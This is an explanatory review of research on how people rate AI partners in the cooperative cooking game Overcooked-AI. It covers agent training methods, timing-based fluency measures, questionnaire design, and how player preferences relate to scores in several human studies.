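# What people think of AI partners in cooperative cooking games: experience, fluency and preference

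## The cooking game and the AI partners people play with

Overcooked is a cooperative video game from 2016 in which players control chefs and race to cook and serve dishes. Overcooked-AI is a simplified research version for two players, often one person and one AI agent. The agent is a program that observes the kitchen and picks a move at each time step. Researchers use the game to measure how well agents work with people. Many researchers now also ask the people what the agent was like to work with and which of several agents they prefer.

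*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the research version of the game. The kitchen is a small grid with onions, dishes, pots and a serving counter. Three onions go into a pot and cook for 20 time steps. A player then scoops the soup into a dish and carries it to the serving counter, which adds 20 points to the players' shared score. Each player has six moves: up, down, left, right, stand still, and "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves, depending on what the player is holding and facing. A player can carry only one thing at a time. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) explains that if both players try to step onto the same square, neither of them moves. This rule causes a good deal of trouble. A round lasts about a minute.

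None of the six moves sends a message, and the standard version has no chat. Both players can see the whole kitchen, so neither has much to tell the other except what they are about to do next.

### One soup, made two ways

In a kitchen where a long counter separates the onions from the pots, a player working alone picks up an onion, walks all the way around the counter, drops the onion in a pot and walks back for the next one. The pot starts cooking after the third onion, and the player fetches a dish while waiting, then collects the soup and carries it to the serving counter. This takes nine "interact" moves, six for the onions and one each for the dish, the soup and the delivery, but the player spends most of the round walking.

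With two players, one can stay beside the onions and set them on the counter while the other stands across from them, picks up each onion and puts it in the pot. Each onion then takes four interactions instead of two, so a soup takes fifteen instead of nine, but nobody has to carry onions around the counter. While the pot cooks, the first player can lay out onions for the next soup. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), whose version of the game uses tomatoes, describes passing over the counter as the better strategy in this kitchen. The strategy works only if the second player notices the onions. If the second player walks past them, the first player ends up with a counter full of onions and no soup, and would have done better alone.

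### Five kitchens

The kitchen with the long counter is Counter Circuit, one of five standard layouts from the 2019 paper. Researchers still run tests on all five, as in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026).

Cramped Room is a single tight space. Either player can do every job, and the difficulty is staying out of each other's way.

In Asymmetric Advantages, each player has a separate room, and the two rooms share the pots. In one room the ingredients are far from the pots and the serving counter is close, and in the other these distances are reversed. Each player could make soup alone, but the pair does better if one fills the pots and the other delivers.

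Coordination Ring is a narrow loop. Both players can go around it clockwise or both counterclockwise, and the two directions work equally well. If they go in opposite directions, they meet head-on.

Forced Coordination puts one player in a room with the onions and dishes and the other in a room with the pots and the serving counter, so neither can deliver anything without the other. It is the only one of the five layouts where a player cannot ignore the partner and cook alone.

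Counter Circuit, finally, has the same two directions of travel as the ring, with the option of passing things across the middle.

### How researchers train the partners

The simplest way to make an agent is self-play. A program repeatedly plays with a copy of itself, and the learning procedure makes the moves that led to points more likely. Points are rare at first because a program that moves at random almost never delivers a soup. Carroll and colleagues therefore gave small extra rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and gradually removed them during training.

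Self-play agents score very well with copies of themselves but often not with people, and the Coordination Ring layout shows why. During training, both copies settle on the same direction of travel, such as clockwise, which then works every time. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither copy gains anything by switching direction alone. A person, however, may walk counterclockwise. Carroll and colleagues saw their self-play agents repeatedly collide with people in this layout until the person gave way.

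Clockwise travel is an example of a convention, which *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. The direction is arbitrary because nothing in the rules favours one over the other. Conventions are an obstacle to zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner never met in training, without practising together first.

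The same training method had produced programs that beat the best human players at Go. Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to explain why it failed here. In a competitive game, a program that plans for the worst case expects 3 points but gets 7 if its human opponent makes a mistake. In a game with a shared score, a program that plans for a perfect partner expects 8 points, but both players get 1 if the human makes a mistake. A partner's mistake lowers the score for both players, especially if the program had no plan for it.

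How much of the trouble comes from conventions is open to dispute. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten self-play agents separately on each layout and then paired them with one another. They also trained a second group of ten, again only in self-play and so never with an unfamiliar partner, but started its practice rounds from situations that had come up when mismatched agents played together.

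| Layout | Self-play agent with its own copy | With another self-play agent | With another agent, after the wider practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

*Average points per round, from Gessler and colleagues.*

In two of the kitchens, agents do as well with a strange partner as with their own copy. In Counter Circuit they lose about five soups out of eight with a stranger, but most of that loss goes away once they have practised from unfamiliar positions. Gessler and colleagues conclude that self-play agents fail mainly because they land in situations they have never seen, and only secondarily because their conventions clash. That seems right for most of the results, but less so for the ring, where there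 are two equally good directions to move in. Even after the wider practice, agents there score 71 points less with a stranger than with their own copy, the largest gap that remains. All of these pairings were between programs, and a person may bring habits that no program in the experiment had.

A second family of agents is built from recordings of people playing. Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 rounds of two people playing together on each layout and trained a program to predict which move a person would make in a given situation. The resulting agent plays somewhat like a person, but it sometimes got stuck repeating one move, so the researchers added a rule that makes it move at random after three steps in the same place. Imitation agents can serve as partners themselves, but more often they take the place of a person in training, while a second agent learns to score well alongside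 them. In most layouts, an agent that practised with a competent imitation from the beginning never learned to play well and let the imitation earn the points. The researchers got around this by starting with self-play and bringing in the imitation gradually.

The third family is population training, in which an agent practises with many simulated partners. This does not help much if the partners all learn together, because they tend to end up playing the same way. Strouse and colleagues avoided this with fictitious co-play, or FCP. They trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that each could settle on its own conventions, and saved copies of each when it was untrained, half-trained and fully trained. Then they froze these copies and trained a new agent to play well with all of them. Including the weaker partners was important. When paired with a program that imitated human play, FCP agents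 averaged 10.6 deliveries a round, while agents that had practised only with the fully trained partners averaged 4.7.

Most of the other agents that people have rated are variations on this idea.

- MEP comes from Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, who reward the simulated partners for varied behaviour and have the final agent practise most with the ones it finds hardest to work with.
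- HSP gives some of the simulated partners private goals, such as a liking for one ingredient. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, designed it for people who want something besides points.
- COLE, from *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination* (2023), keeps adding the strategy that the rest of the population would do best to have as a teammate. The paper calls this being "preferred", but the preference is a calculation over programs and no person is involved in it.
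- CoMeDi is the method of Sarkar and colleagues: each new simulated partner has to score well with itself and badly with the earlier ones, which pushes it towards a different convention.
- E3T does without a population. According to *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), its practice partner is a copy of the agent that sometimes moves at random, and the agent also learns to predict the partner's next move.
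- GAMMA, from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), learns a model of how partners play, from human or simulated rounds, and generates new practice partners from it.
- CEC goes back to self-play and changes the kitchen instead of the partner. The generator that Jha and colleagues wrote can produce up to 1.16 × 10^17 different solvable layouts.

Agents trained in changing kitchens still form conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a group of agents with CEC and placed each in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, holding an onion. Some favoured the clockwise route and others the counterclockwise one.

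### From counting soups to asking players

Carroll and colleagues built the game to show that self-play's success in competitive games might not carry over to cooperation, so they wanted a task where the hard part was coordinating with a person. They recruited 60 people online, and each person played all five layouts with one kind of agent. The agent trained with an imitation of human play earned more than the self-play and population agents in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the other two.

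Some players watched the agent or got in its way instead of trying to cook, apparently to see what would make it break. The researchers removed those rounds. When the rounds were included, the lead over self-play narrowed and fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). The study compared the agents on reward and reports no ratings from the players.

The game still became popular among researchers. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) say the 2019 project provided a web version that any mix of people and programs could play, and that it led to a large amount of follow-up work. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination.

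Researchers gradually began asking players more about their experience. Strouse and colleagues asked 114 people which of their last two partners they preferred, in the first large study of its kind. In 2023, *PECAN* had players give the agents subjective ratings, Yu and colleagues collected opinions on how much each agent had helped, and *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* provided a procedure, including rating scales, that other researchers could use for such experiments. Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 25 players that year. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues had 73 people answer seven items after every round, including whether the agent got in the way and whether they had enjoyed playing with it.

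It is worth asking people what they think of their AI partners because the score counts soups but not which player stepped aside so they could be delivered. In Cramped Room, the 2019 self-play agents took one fixed route to the serving counter even when a person was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear. The score went up because the person had adapted to the agent.

People may also want something that the points don't measure, so the partner with the best score may not be the one they prefer. Yu and colleagues describe a kitchen that accepts onion soup or tomato soup, where tomatoes take many extra steps. Every partner in the FCP pool had settled on onions, so the FCP agent learned to cook only onion soup. When a person wanted to cook tomatoes, it kept adding onions to the pot and ruined the soup. This was consistent with its training, since onions earn more per minute, but the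 person might still have preferred a different partner.

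## What fluency means and how players' experience is measured

Researchers borrowed the word "fluency" from robotics. Hoffman's MIT doctoral thesis, *Ensemble* (2007), explores ways to get robots past "stop-and-go rigidity", in which one partner acts while the other waits. *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, 2019) defines fluency as "the coordinated meshing of joint activities between members of a well-synchronized team". The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires about robots, gives Hoffman's longer definition in its entry *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), where partners time their actions precisely and adjust their plans to one another as they go, often with very little talk.

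The definition of fluency leaves out how much the team gets done. Two cooks can work together smoothly and still choose a slow way of making soup, and a pair that keeps bumping into each other can finish with a high score. So researchers measure fluency separately from the score, by timing the partners or asking them.

### Timing two cooks

Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel, in *MAD-TN*, list four timing measures that Hoffman discusses:

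- Human idle time is how long the person does nothing.
- Agent idle time is how long the robot or program does nothing.
- Concurrent activity is how long both are busy at once.
- Functional delay is the gap between the moment one partner finishes a step and the moment the other starts the step that depends on it. It is negative if the second partner starts early.

Suppose a person called Maya and an agent spend 20 seconds passing onions across the long counter in Counter Circuit.

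| Maya | The agent |
|---|---|
| 0–4 s: puts the first onion on the counter | 0–6 s: stands still |
| 4–8 s: puts the second onion on the counter | 6–10 s: takes the first onion to the pot |
| 8–12 s: stands still | 10–14 s: takes the second onion to the pot |
| 12–16 s: puts the third onion on the counter | 14–15 s: stands still |
| 16–20 s: fetches a dish | 15–19 s: takes the third onion to the pot |
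| | 19–20 s: stands still |

*An invented timeline.*

Maya stands still for 4 of the 20 seconds, so human idle time is 20%. The agent stands still for 8 seconds, or 40%. Both are busy from 6 to 8, 12 to 14 and 15 to 19 seconds, so concurrent activity is 8 seconds, or 40%. The agent sets off for each of the first two onions 2 seconds after Maya puts it down, but starts towards the third 1 second before it is there. The functional delays of +2, +2 and −1 seconds therefore add up to 3 seconds, or 15% of the time. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) also uses percentages of the total time and counts collisions separately.

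An agent can easily lower its idle time and raise concurrent activity, both supposed signs of a fluent team, without speeding up the work. If the agent paced up and down instead of standing still, its idle time would fall to zero and concurrent activity would double to 16 seconds, but the onions would reach the pot at the same moments. Functional delay would stay at 3 seconds, which makes it the hardest of the four measures to improve through useless movement.

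Idle time also depends on the task. In Forced Coordination, the player beside the pots has to wait for the first onion however good the partner is. *Grip-that-there* (2021) compared several ways of dividing work between a person and a robot and found that people were idle much of the time under all of them, though the amount varied with the type of task. Idle times are therefore best compared between partners in the same kitchen.

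Hoffman showed online participants videos of a simulated person and robot taking turns at a task and asked how fluent the teamwork looked. According to Isaacson and colleagues, functional delay was the measure that correlated most strongly with the answers. Human idle time also correlated with them, but robot idle time and concurrent activity did not.

Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, tried this again with videos of a real robot. They made sets of three videos that differed mainly in one timing measure and had about 50 people rate each set on eight items. Most of the ratings hardly changed. The clearest effect came from concurrent activity. More viewers agreed that the team worked fluently together when both partners were active for 49% of the task time than when both were active for 28%. The data were 33 times as likely if this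 rating really differed between the two videos as if it didn't. The time when both partners were idle also fell, which may have contributed. Functional delay, Hoffman's best predictor, had no detectable effect on that item and only very weak effects on two others.

The two studies roughly disagree about which measure matters, and *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) notes that there is no consensus on the best one. Both studies also asked people who were watching. A player who has to wait four seconds in the middle of a round may mind it more than someone who sees it in a video. Isaacson and colleagues suspect that people get especially frustrated when a robot holds them up, and propose measuring how long a partner who is ready to use something has to wait for it. None of the four original measures captures that kind of waiting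 separately.

### What the questionnaires ask

The other approach is to ask the players. Most questionnaires use Likert items, which are statements that people rate on a scale, often from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

Hoffman's scale has eight items. Two mention fluency directly, and others cover whether the robot was unintelligent, untrustworthy or uncooperative. One covers whether the human was the most important member of the team, which seems to have little to do with fluency. Weiss and colleagues report that this was the weakest item in Hoffman's own study and that Hoffman thought later researchers could drop it. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database credited the scale with 6 of 13 recommended steps in building a questionnaire and judged that the final items do not capture fluency as Hoffman had defined it.

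Researchers who study games usually borrow a few such items and add their own. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) adapted Hoffman's scale into 11 items for an on-screen game in which a person and a simulated robot divide up tasks. *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2022) used four items in a study with the cooking game. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used one.

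| Quality | What players rate or answer | Asked by |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The team worked fluently together | Liu and colleagues |
| Coordination | The partner and I coordinated well | Kang and colleagues |
| Predictability | I could tell what the partner was trying to do | Zhao and colleagues |
| Adaptiveness | Our coordination improved during the round | Zhao and colleagues |
| Perceptiveness | The partner could tell what I was trying to do | Zhao and colleagues |
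| Helpfulness | I had to carry the team (agreeing counts against the partner) | Liu and colleagues |
| Competence | I am confident that the partner can help me | Liu and colleagues |
| Preference | Which partner would you choose if you did this again? | Liu and colleagues |

*Shortened wording.*

Some of these items are about the partner and others are about the pair. A player could truthfully give "Our coordination improved during the round" a high rating either because the agent adapted or because the player learned to keep out of its way, as people did with the self-play agents of Carroll and colleagues.

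### Collisions and ratings from the same rounds

Kang and colleagues recorded both what happened in the kitchen and what players thought of it. Their agent, SBC (state-blocked coordination), practises with simulated partners that lose points for getting into certain situations, such as standing on a particular square, and so have to find other ways to make the soup. Forty people each played 35 one-minute rounds, one with each of seven agents (SBC and six others) in each of the five standard kitchens. The players were not told which agent they had, and the order varied from person to person.

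The software counted the moves that failed because the other player was in the way. After each round, players rated the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team" from 1 to 7.

SBC had the fewest collisions per delivered soup and the highest average rating. The rating is hard to interpret because SBC also had the highest score in every kitchen. Players may have noticed that they were bumping into the agent less, or they may have seen a lot of soup delivered and concluded that the teamwork was good. Kang and colleagues call the rating "coordination fluency", but a player thinking only of the score could easily have agreed with the statement.

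Counting collisions per delivery makes higher-scoring pairs look smoother, even if they collide just as often. If two pairs each collide 12 times in games of the same length, and one delivers four soups while the other delivers six, the first pair has three collisions per delivery and the second has two. Counting collisions per minute would avoid this.

The study recorded a score, a number of collisions and a rating for each of its 1,400 rounds. Researchers could use these data to separate the two explanations by comparing rounds in which the same player made the same number of soups in the same kitchen but collided with the partner a different number of times. If players gave lower ratings to the rounds with more collisions, then they minded the collisions themselves, and not just the soups they lost because of them.

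### When to ask, and what to have people choose

Ratings after every round, as in Kang's study, show roughly how much partners differ, and researchers can compare each rating with the score from the same round. But a player who gives the first partner a 6 hasn't played with the others yet, and has little room left on the scale if one of them is far better. People also use scales differently, so one player's 4 may mean the same as another's 6. This matters less when every player rates every agent, because researchers can then compare ratings from the same person.

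Players can choose between two partners instead of rating them on a scale. Strouse and colleagues had people choose between their last two partners, and in the strategy-matching study players chose between two agents they had just played with in the same kitchen. A choice does not show how strong the preference is, and players who noticed no difference still have to pick one. A 55 to 45 split among 100 players could easily be due to chance.

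Ranking all the partners at the end lets people compare them directly, provided they remember the earlier ones. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, 66 people played with three unnamed agents in Burrito, another cooking game. They filled in a survey after each agent and finally ranked the agents by how easy they were to cooperate with. This is a narrower question than which partner people would want, because a partner that only stays out of the way might be very easy to cooperate with.

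Preferences can also change during a session. Liu and colleagues had people choose their favourite of three robots after every nine rounds, five times in all. One robot kept to its original plan unless the plan became impossible, another changed its plan after the person had finished a task, and the third predicted where the person was going and changed its plan early. The predictive robot's share of the votes grew as people got more experience, so asking only after the first nine rounds would have shown a weaker preference for it.

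All of these are stated preferences, and nothing happens to players who answer carelessly. A revealed preference comes from a choice that decides which partner the player gets next. Researchers have offered people such choices in Coins, a simple collecting game, and with partners whose behaviour the player can control. Players have more reason to choose carefully when they have to play with the partner they pick. However, if they are also paid for points, they may pick the partner they expect to earn the most with, even if they liked another better. Paying a fixed amount for the rounds after the choice would remove that incentive.

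### One verdict or several

When a questionnaire has several items, researchers often add up the answers and report a number called Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the answers rise and fall together. For *k* items,

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total)

Variance measures how spread out the answers are, and the total is the sum of a player's answers. For example, four items might each have a variance of 1. If the answers to different items are unrelated, the total has a variance of 4 and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/4) = 0. If each player gives the same answer to all four items, the total has a variance of 16 and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/16) = 1.

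A high alpha is usually good, because it means that the summed score is not mostly noise. Alpha was 0.92 for the four items in the strategy-matching study. If the items vary about equally, the average correlation between pairs of items is about 0.74.

But those items asked about four different things, including whether the player could predict the agent and whether the agent understood the player. An agent can be predictable without understanding the player, for example if it always circles the kitchen clockwise regardless of what the player does. With correlations this high, players who found an agent predictable usually thought it understood them as well. A high alpha could mean that the better agent was better in both respects. It could also mean that players formed a general opinion of the partner, perhaps from the score, and gave that opinion four times, which psychologists call a halo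 effect.

The ratings that Liu and colleagues collected also seem to rise together. They averaged their items into scores for fluency, contribution, trust, capability and perceptiveness. The robot that reacted late scored 0.72 points higher than the one that stuck to its plan, and a robot that was told the person's goal in advance scored another 1.44 points higher. There was no sign that these gains differed among the five qualities (p = .93). If the players were making five separate judgements, it is a little surprising that trust rose about as much as perceptiveness, although the higher-rated robots may have been better in every way.

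Alpha also rises as a questionnaire gets longer. Items with an average correlation of only 0.3 give an alpha of 0.63 if there are four of them and 0.84 if there are twelve. Factor analysis is a better check because it shows whether some items correlate more closely with each other than with the rest. According to the HRI Scale Database, Hoffman's scale has not been factor-analyzed.

It would be better still to run an experiment with two agents that score the same but differ in one way, such as whether they always take the same route. If players rated the two differently only on predictability, that would show they can tell predictability apart from their general opinion of an agent.

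### Three ways for ratings and scores to diverge

People may say that players' opinions "don't follow the score" and mean quite different things by it.

Players may prefer the agent that scores lower. Suppose agent A makes six soups a round with the average player and agent B makes five, but 65 out of 100 players choose B. A developer who picked the higher-scoring agent would give most players the partner they didn't choose.

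Two agents can also have equal scores and unequal ratings. If both make five soups and players rate one 5.4 and the other 4.1, something other than the average score must explain the difference in ratings. In this case, the developer can choose the better-liked agent without lowering the score. However, a difference in scores that is not statistically significant does not show that the scores are equal, though many papers treat it that way. A small study may miss a gap of half a soup that is still large enough for players to notice. To call the scores equal, researchers should decide beforehand on the largest gap that would not matter and then show that the real gap is smaller.

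Finally, some trait of the partner may predict the ratings after the score has been taken into account. Suppose that the average ratings for a large number of rounds come out like this:

| Soups in the round | Partner seldom in the way | Partner often in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 4.6 |

*Invented ratings on a seven-point scale.*

Each extra soup adds 0.6 points to a partner's rating, and often being in the way subtracts 1 point, whatever the score. So players care about being obstructed, but they still give 4.6 to the obstructive partner who makes five soups and only 4.4 to the considerate one who makes three. A trait can affect ratings even if players rate the higher scorer above the lower one in every comparison, so a result like this doesn't show that people want a lower-scoring partner.

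How the trait is measured also matters. Software can count how often the partner got in the way, which keeps that measurement separate from the players' rating. If players are instead asked whether the partner got in the way, a general dislike of the agent could produce both their answer and their rating, and the trait would seem to predict the rating even if the partner had never obstructed anyone.

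### What can go wrong

Rounds in both the state-blocking study and the strategy-matching study lasted 60 seconds. In Coordination Ring, a player can spend much of that time finding out which way the agent goes round. Ratings from such short rounds are mostly first impressions, which may be adequate for testing how agents do with strangers but are a poor guide to what it would be like to cook with the same agent for an hour. Longer rounds help, and so do repeated rounds with the same partner. Liu and colleagues had every person play 15 rounds with each robot, so they could see preferences develop.

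The choice of kitchen can determine which agent players prefer. In the strategy-matching study, players preferred one agent in Forced Coordination and the other in Coordination Ring. Using all five layouts is safer, as long as the results for each are reported alongside the average.

Players also get better with practice, so the first agent they meet has to work with a beginner. An average agent may seem wonderful right after a terrible one. Varying the order, as Kang and colleagues did, spreads these effects over all the agents so that none benefits on average, but the effects remain in each person's answers. A practice round with an agent outside the comparison helps with players' inexperience, and Liu and colleagues had people start with a grey robot for this purpose. Long sessions instead put later agents at a disadvantage, since some players are probably bored by the thirty-fifth round.

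Training involves chance, so two runs of the same method can produce quite different agents. Kang and colleagues trained ten copies of FCP, the agent that practises with frozen self-play partners, for Counter Circuit. When each copy played with a duplicate of itself, the average score was 103 points, with a standard deviation of 43 (about two soups). If players meet only one copy, they may be reacting to that copy in particular, and the result is weak evidence about the method. In the human study, Kang and colleagues used five copies of each agent, so the 40 players judged only five examples of a method. The statistics should allow for differences between copies as well as between people, which is easier with more copies, even if each one plays with fewer people.

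Many participants are paid workers on online platforms, and some of them rush. Liu and colleagues started with 234 people and removed 32 who failed simple attention checks. They paid $1.20 for about 15 minutes, plus a bonus for finishing tasks quickly, which gave people a reason to like fast robots. Zhao and colleagues removed four people who had pressed fewer than ten keys in at least one round. Exclusion rules like these make sense, but they can change the outcome, as they did for Carroll and colleagues. It is best to fix the rules before collecting data and to publish the results with and without the exclusions. Attention checks don't affect who signs up, so it would also be useful to repeat a study with people recruited another way.

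With many agents and questions, some differences will appear by chance. Seven agents make 21 pairs, which gives 105 comparisons across five kitchens. Even if all the agents were equally good, about five of these comparisons would pass the usual 5% test for significance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, but this also makes real differences harder to detect. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by naming in advance the one or two comparisons they care about. Zhao and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses before the study and also used the correction.

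Researchers mostly test agents they have built themselves. In Kang's study, SBC came first on score, collisions and ratings. In the Burrito study, the authors' own agent also scored highest in all six survey categories. Both studies hid the agents' identities, so the players weren't just being polite to the researchers, but this doesn't control for how well each agent was prepared. Kang and colleagues tuned two settings of SBC separately for each kitchen. They trained their version of FCP with saved copies of ten self-play agents, whereas Strouse and colleagues had used 32. That may have made little difference, or it may have given players a weaker FCP agent than the original. Giving every method the same amount of tuning would help, as would using the trained agents that the original authors released. The most convincing test would come from a group with no agent of its own in the comparison.

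## Whether players prefer the partner they score most with

Players usually prefer the agent they score most with if its scores are well above the others'. In four studies that recorded both scores and preferences, the agent with the highest average score was also the favourite. The other agents often rank differently by score than by preference.

### Ten choices per player

In the study by Strouse and colleagues, 114 people each played 20 one-minute rounds, four in each of the five standard kitchens. After every second round, they said on a five-point scale which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. They earned $4 plus 10 cents per soup. The average bonus was $6.74, for a little over three soups a round, so most of their pay depended on the score.

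FCP, the agent that practises with frozen self-play agents at three skill levels, scored the most. The other four agents were a plain self-play agent; PP, which came from a group of 32 agents that had learned together; BCP, which had practised with an imitation of human play; and a version of FCP that had practised only with fully trained partners.

| FCP compared with | Lead in soups | Lead in preference | p-value for preference |
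|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 12.3 | 4.9 | < .001 |
| PP | 8.2 | 2.5 | .011 |
| BCP | 7.8 | 2.0 | .047 |
| FCP with fully trained partners only | 14.4 | 3.0 | .003 |

*Leads in standard errors, from Strouse and colleagues. A lead of about 2 is just statistically significant.*

The leads in preference look much smaller than the leads in soups, partly because there were fewer preferences to analyse. Each agent played about 456 rounds, but players gave only 1,140 preferences, or about 114 for each of the ten pairs of agents. Strouse and colleagues call the preference for FCP strong. That seems fair for the preference over self-play but too generous for the preference over BCP, which is barely significant and would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons.

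FCP was the most consistent favourite across the kitchens, but players sometimes preferred another agent in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, even though FCP scored at least about as well as its rivals there. In both kitchens the players have separate rooms, so they can't get in each other's way. If people liked FCP because it was good at moving around them, they would have had less reason to prefer it there. FCP's lead in soups may also have been smaller in those kitchens, which would explain the same result without any reference to how it moved.

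At the end, Strouse and colleagues asked players to comment on their partners. One wrote that some partners moved around them while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". The same player found it most efficient when a partner picked one job, such as filling the pot, and left the rest to them. Another, who moved more slowly than the agents, preferred those that would accept tomatoes and plates by hand. One player called some partners "chaotic" and couldn't find a way to adapt to them. Another was less critical and wrote, "Oh man I never laughed so much in my life."

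Players preferred BCP to PP (p = .003), although the two did not differ significantly in the number of soups delivered. A non-significant difference can hide a real one, as the previous section explained, but any real difference here is likely to be small. FCP led BCP by 7.8 standard errors and PP by 8.2, so BCP led PP by only about 0.4 standard errors. Even allowing for the usual margin of error, BCP's lead over PP would be less than a third of FCP's lead over BCP. Yet players' preference for BCP over PP was statistically clearer than their preference for FCP over BCP.

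Players who thought only about their bonus would have had almost no reason to favour BCP. Its training may explain why players favoured it anyway. Strouse and colleagues found that people move rarely, a behaviour that self-play and PP agents never encounter in training. BCP was trained with a model that imitates people, so its training included partners that stand still. It may therefore have played better when a person stopped to think, though the study did not test this.

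### One partner or the other

Loo, Gong and Meghjani (2023), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a similar study with 72 players. The lower level of their agent, HiPT, learns four to six styles of play, each meant to suit a different kind of partner. The upper level chooses a style every 20 to 40 time steps, or about three to six seconds.

Loo and colleagues compared HiPT with FCP, which they retrained with the same 16 simulated partners as HiPT, and with an agent that had trained with an imitation of human play. Each player had three practice games with an agent outside the comparison, then played ten pairs of one-minute games. The two games in a pair used the same kitchen but different agents, and after each pair the player had to choose one of the two agents.

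HiPT averaged 19 points more than FCP (nearly one soup) and 64 points more than the other agent (just over three soups), and players also liked it best. About 65% of the players described themselves as very experienced with video games, and HiPT came first both among them and among moderately experienced players. Only four players had little experience, too few to analyse.

Loo and colleagues report a "strong correlation" between an agent's average reward and players' preference for it, and conclude that people prefer partners who bring in more reward. They give no coefficient, but one based on only three agents would be weak evidence. Even if scores and preferences were unrelated, three agents would rank in the same order on both measures one time in six. A correlation across three points has to exceed 0.99 to be statistically significant.

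The 720 individual choices would be far more informative than the three averages, because researchers could check whether each player picked the partner they had just scored more with. Suppose HiPT won 65% of its comparisons. Perhaps 65% of players scored more with HiPT, and everyone chose the partner they had scored more with. Or perhaps 65% liked the way HiPT played, including many who had scored more with its rival. The averages would be the same in both cases, but players would be choosing by score only in the first. All four studies collected the data needed for this check, but their published results compare averages.

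Players' preference for HiPT is a little surprising, because its training could easily have produced a partner that tries to deliver every soup itself. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, Loo and colleagues took 20 points from the agent whenever its partner delivered a soup, which cancelled the reward for that soup. They did this to make the agent learn every job.

### Four agents in one kitchen

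The agent in *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), also called CooT, ranked first on score, ratings and preference, but the other agents ranked differently from one measure to another. CooT is a transformer, the kind of network used in large language models. It receives a record of up to five recent rounds with its partner and predicts which move would suit that partner best. It learned to do this from recordings of programs that had each trained to work with one particular partner.

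Wang and colleagues compared CooT with MEP, HSP and an imitation agent. MEP and HSP are the two population methods in which simulated partners vary their behaviour or pursue private goals. The imitation agent copied the expert programs that CooT learned from, rather than people, and chose its actions using only the current situation in the kitchen.

Thirty-six people played 32 rounds of about 40 seconds each in Coordination Ring. They played eight rounds in a row with each agent, in random order, and could tell the agents apart only by colour. After each block, they rated the agent and wrote a comment.

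| Agent | Points with programs | Points with people | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Ranked first by | Negative comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 players | 13 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 players | 11 |
| Imitation agent | 26.2 | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 players | 19 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 players | 21 |

*Averages per round in Coordination Ring, from Wang and colleagues.*

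The imitation agent scored only 2 points less than MEP, a difference of one soup in ten rounds, but players rated its collaboration 2.0 and MEP's 3.4. They also rated it lower than HSP, even though it scored 10.5 points more, or about one soup every two rounds. CooT outscored MEP by the same 10.5 points, but in that case players gave the higher scorer the better rating.

Wang and colleagues also tested the agents in this kitchen with ten programs that had fixed habits and didn't adjust to their partner. The first column shows those scores. The imitation agent was by far the weakest, with 26 points to MEP's 40, but it nearly caught up when it played with people. People probably worked around its mistakes, just as they learned to keep clear of the self-play agents in 2019. Having to do the adapting would explain why they rated it poorly.

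Some of the comments fit this. "It seems that we are working separately," one player wrote about the imitation agent, adding that it neither helped nor undid their work. Another complained that it stopped moving while finished soup sat in both pots. A person can make soup alone in Coordination Ring, so much of the 51 points may have been the player's own work. Having people play a few rounds alone would show how much. The comparison with programs is rough because some of them had odd habits that few people share, such as avoiding dishes.

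The average scores with people have margins of 3.8 to 9.5 points, but Wang and colleagues don't say what the margins measure, so it's unclear how certain these differences are. If the margins show how much scores varied from player to player, the imitation agent's lead over HSP is almost certainly real. But if they are standard errors, that lead and CooT's lead over MEP could easily be due to chance.

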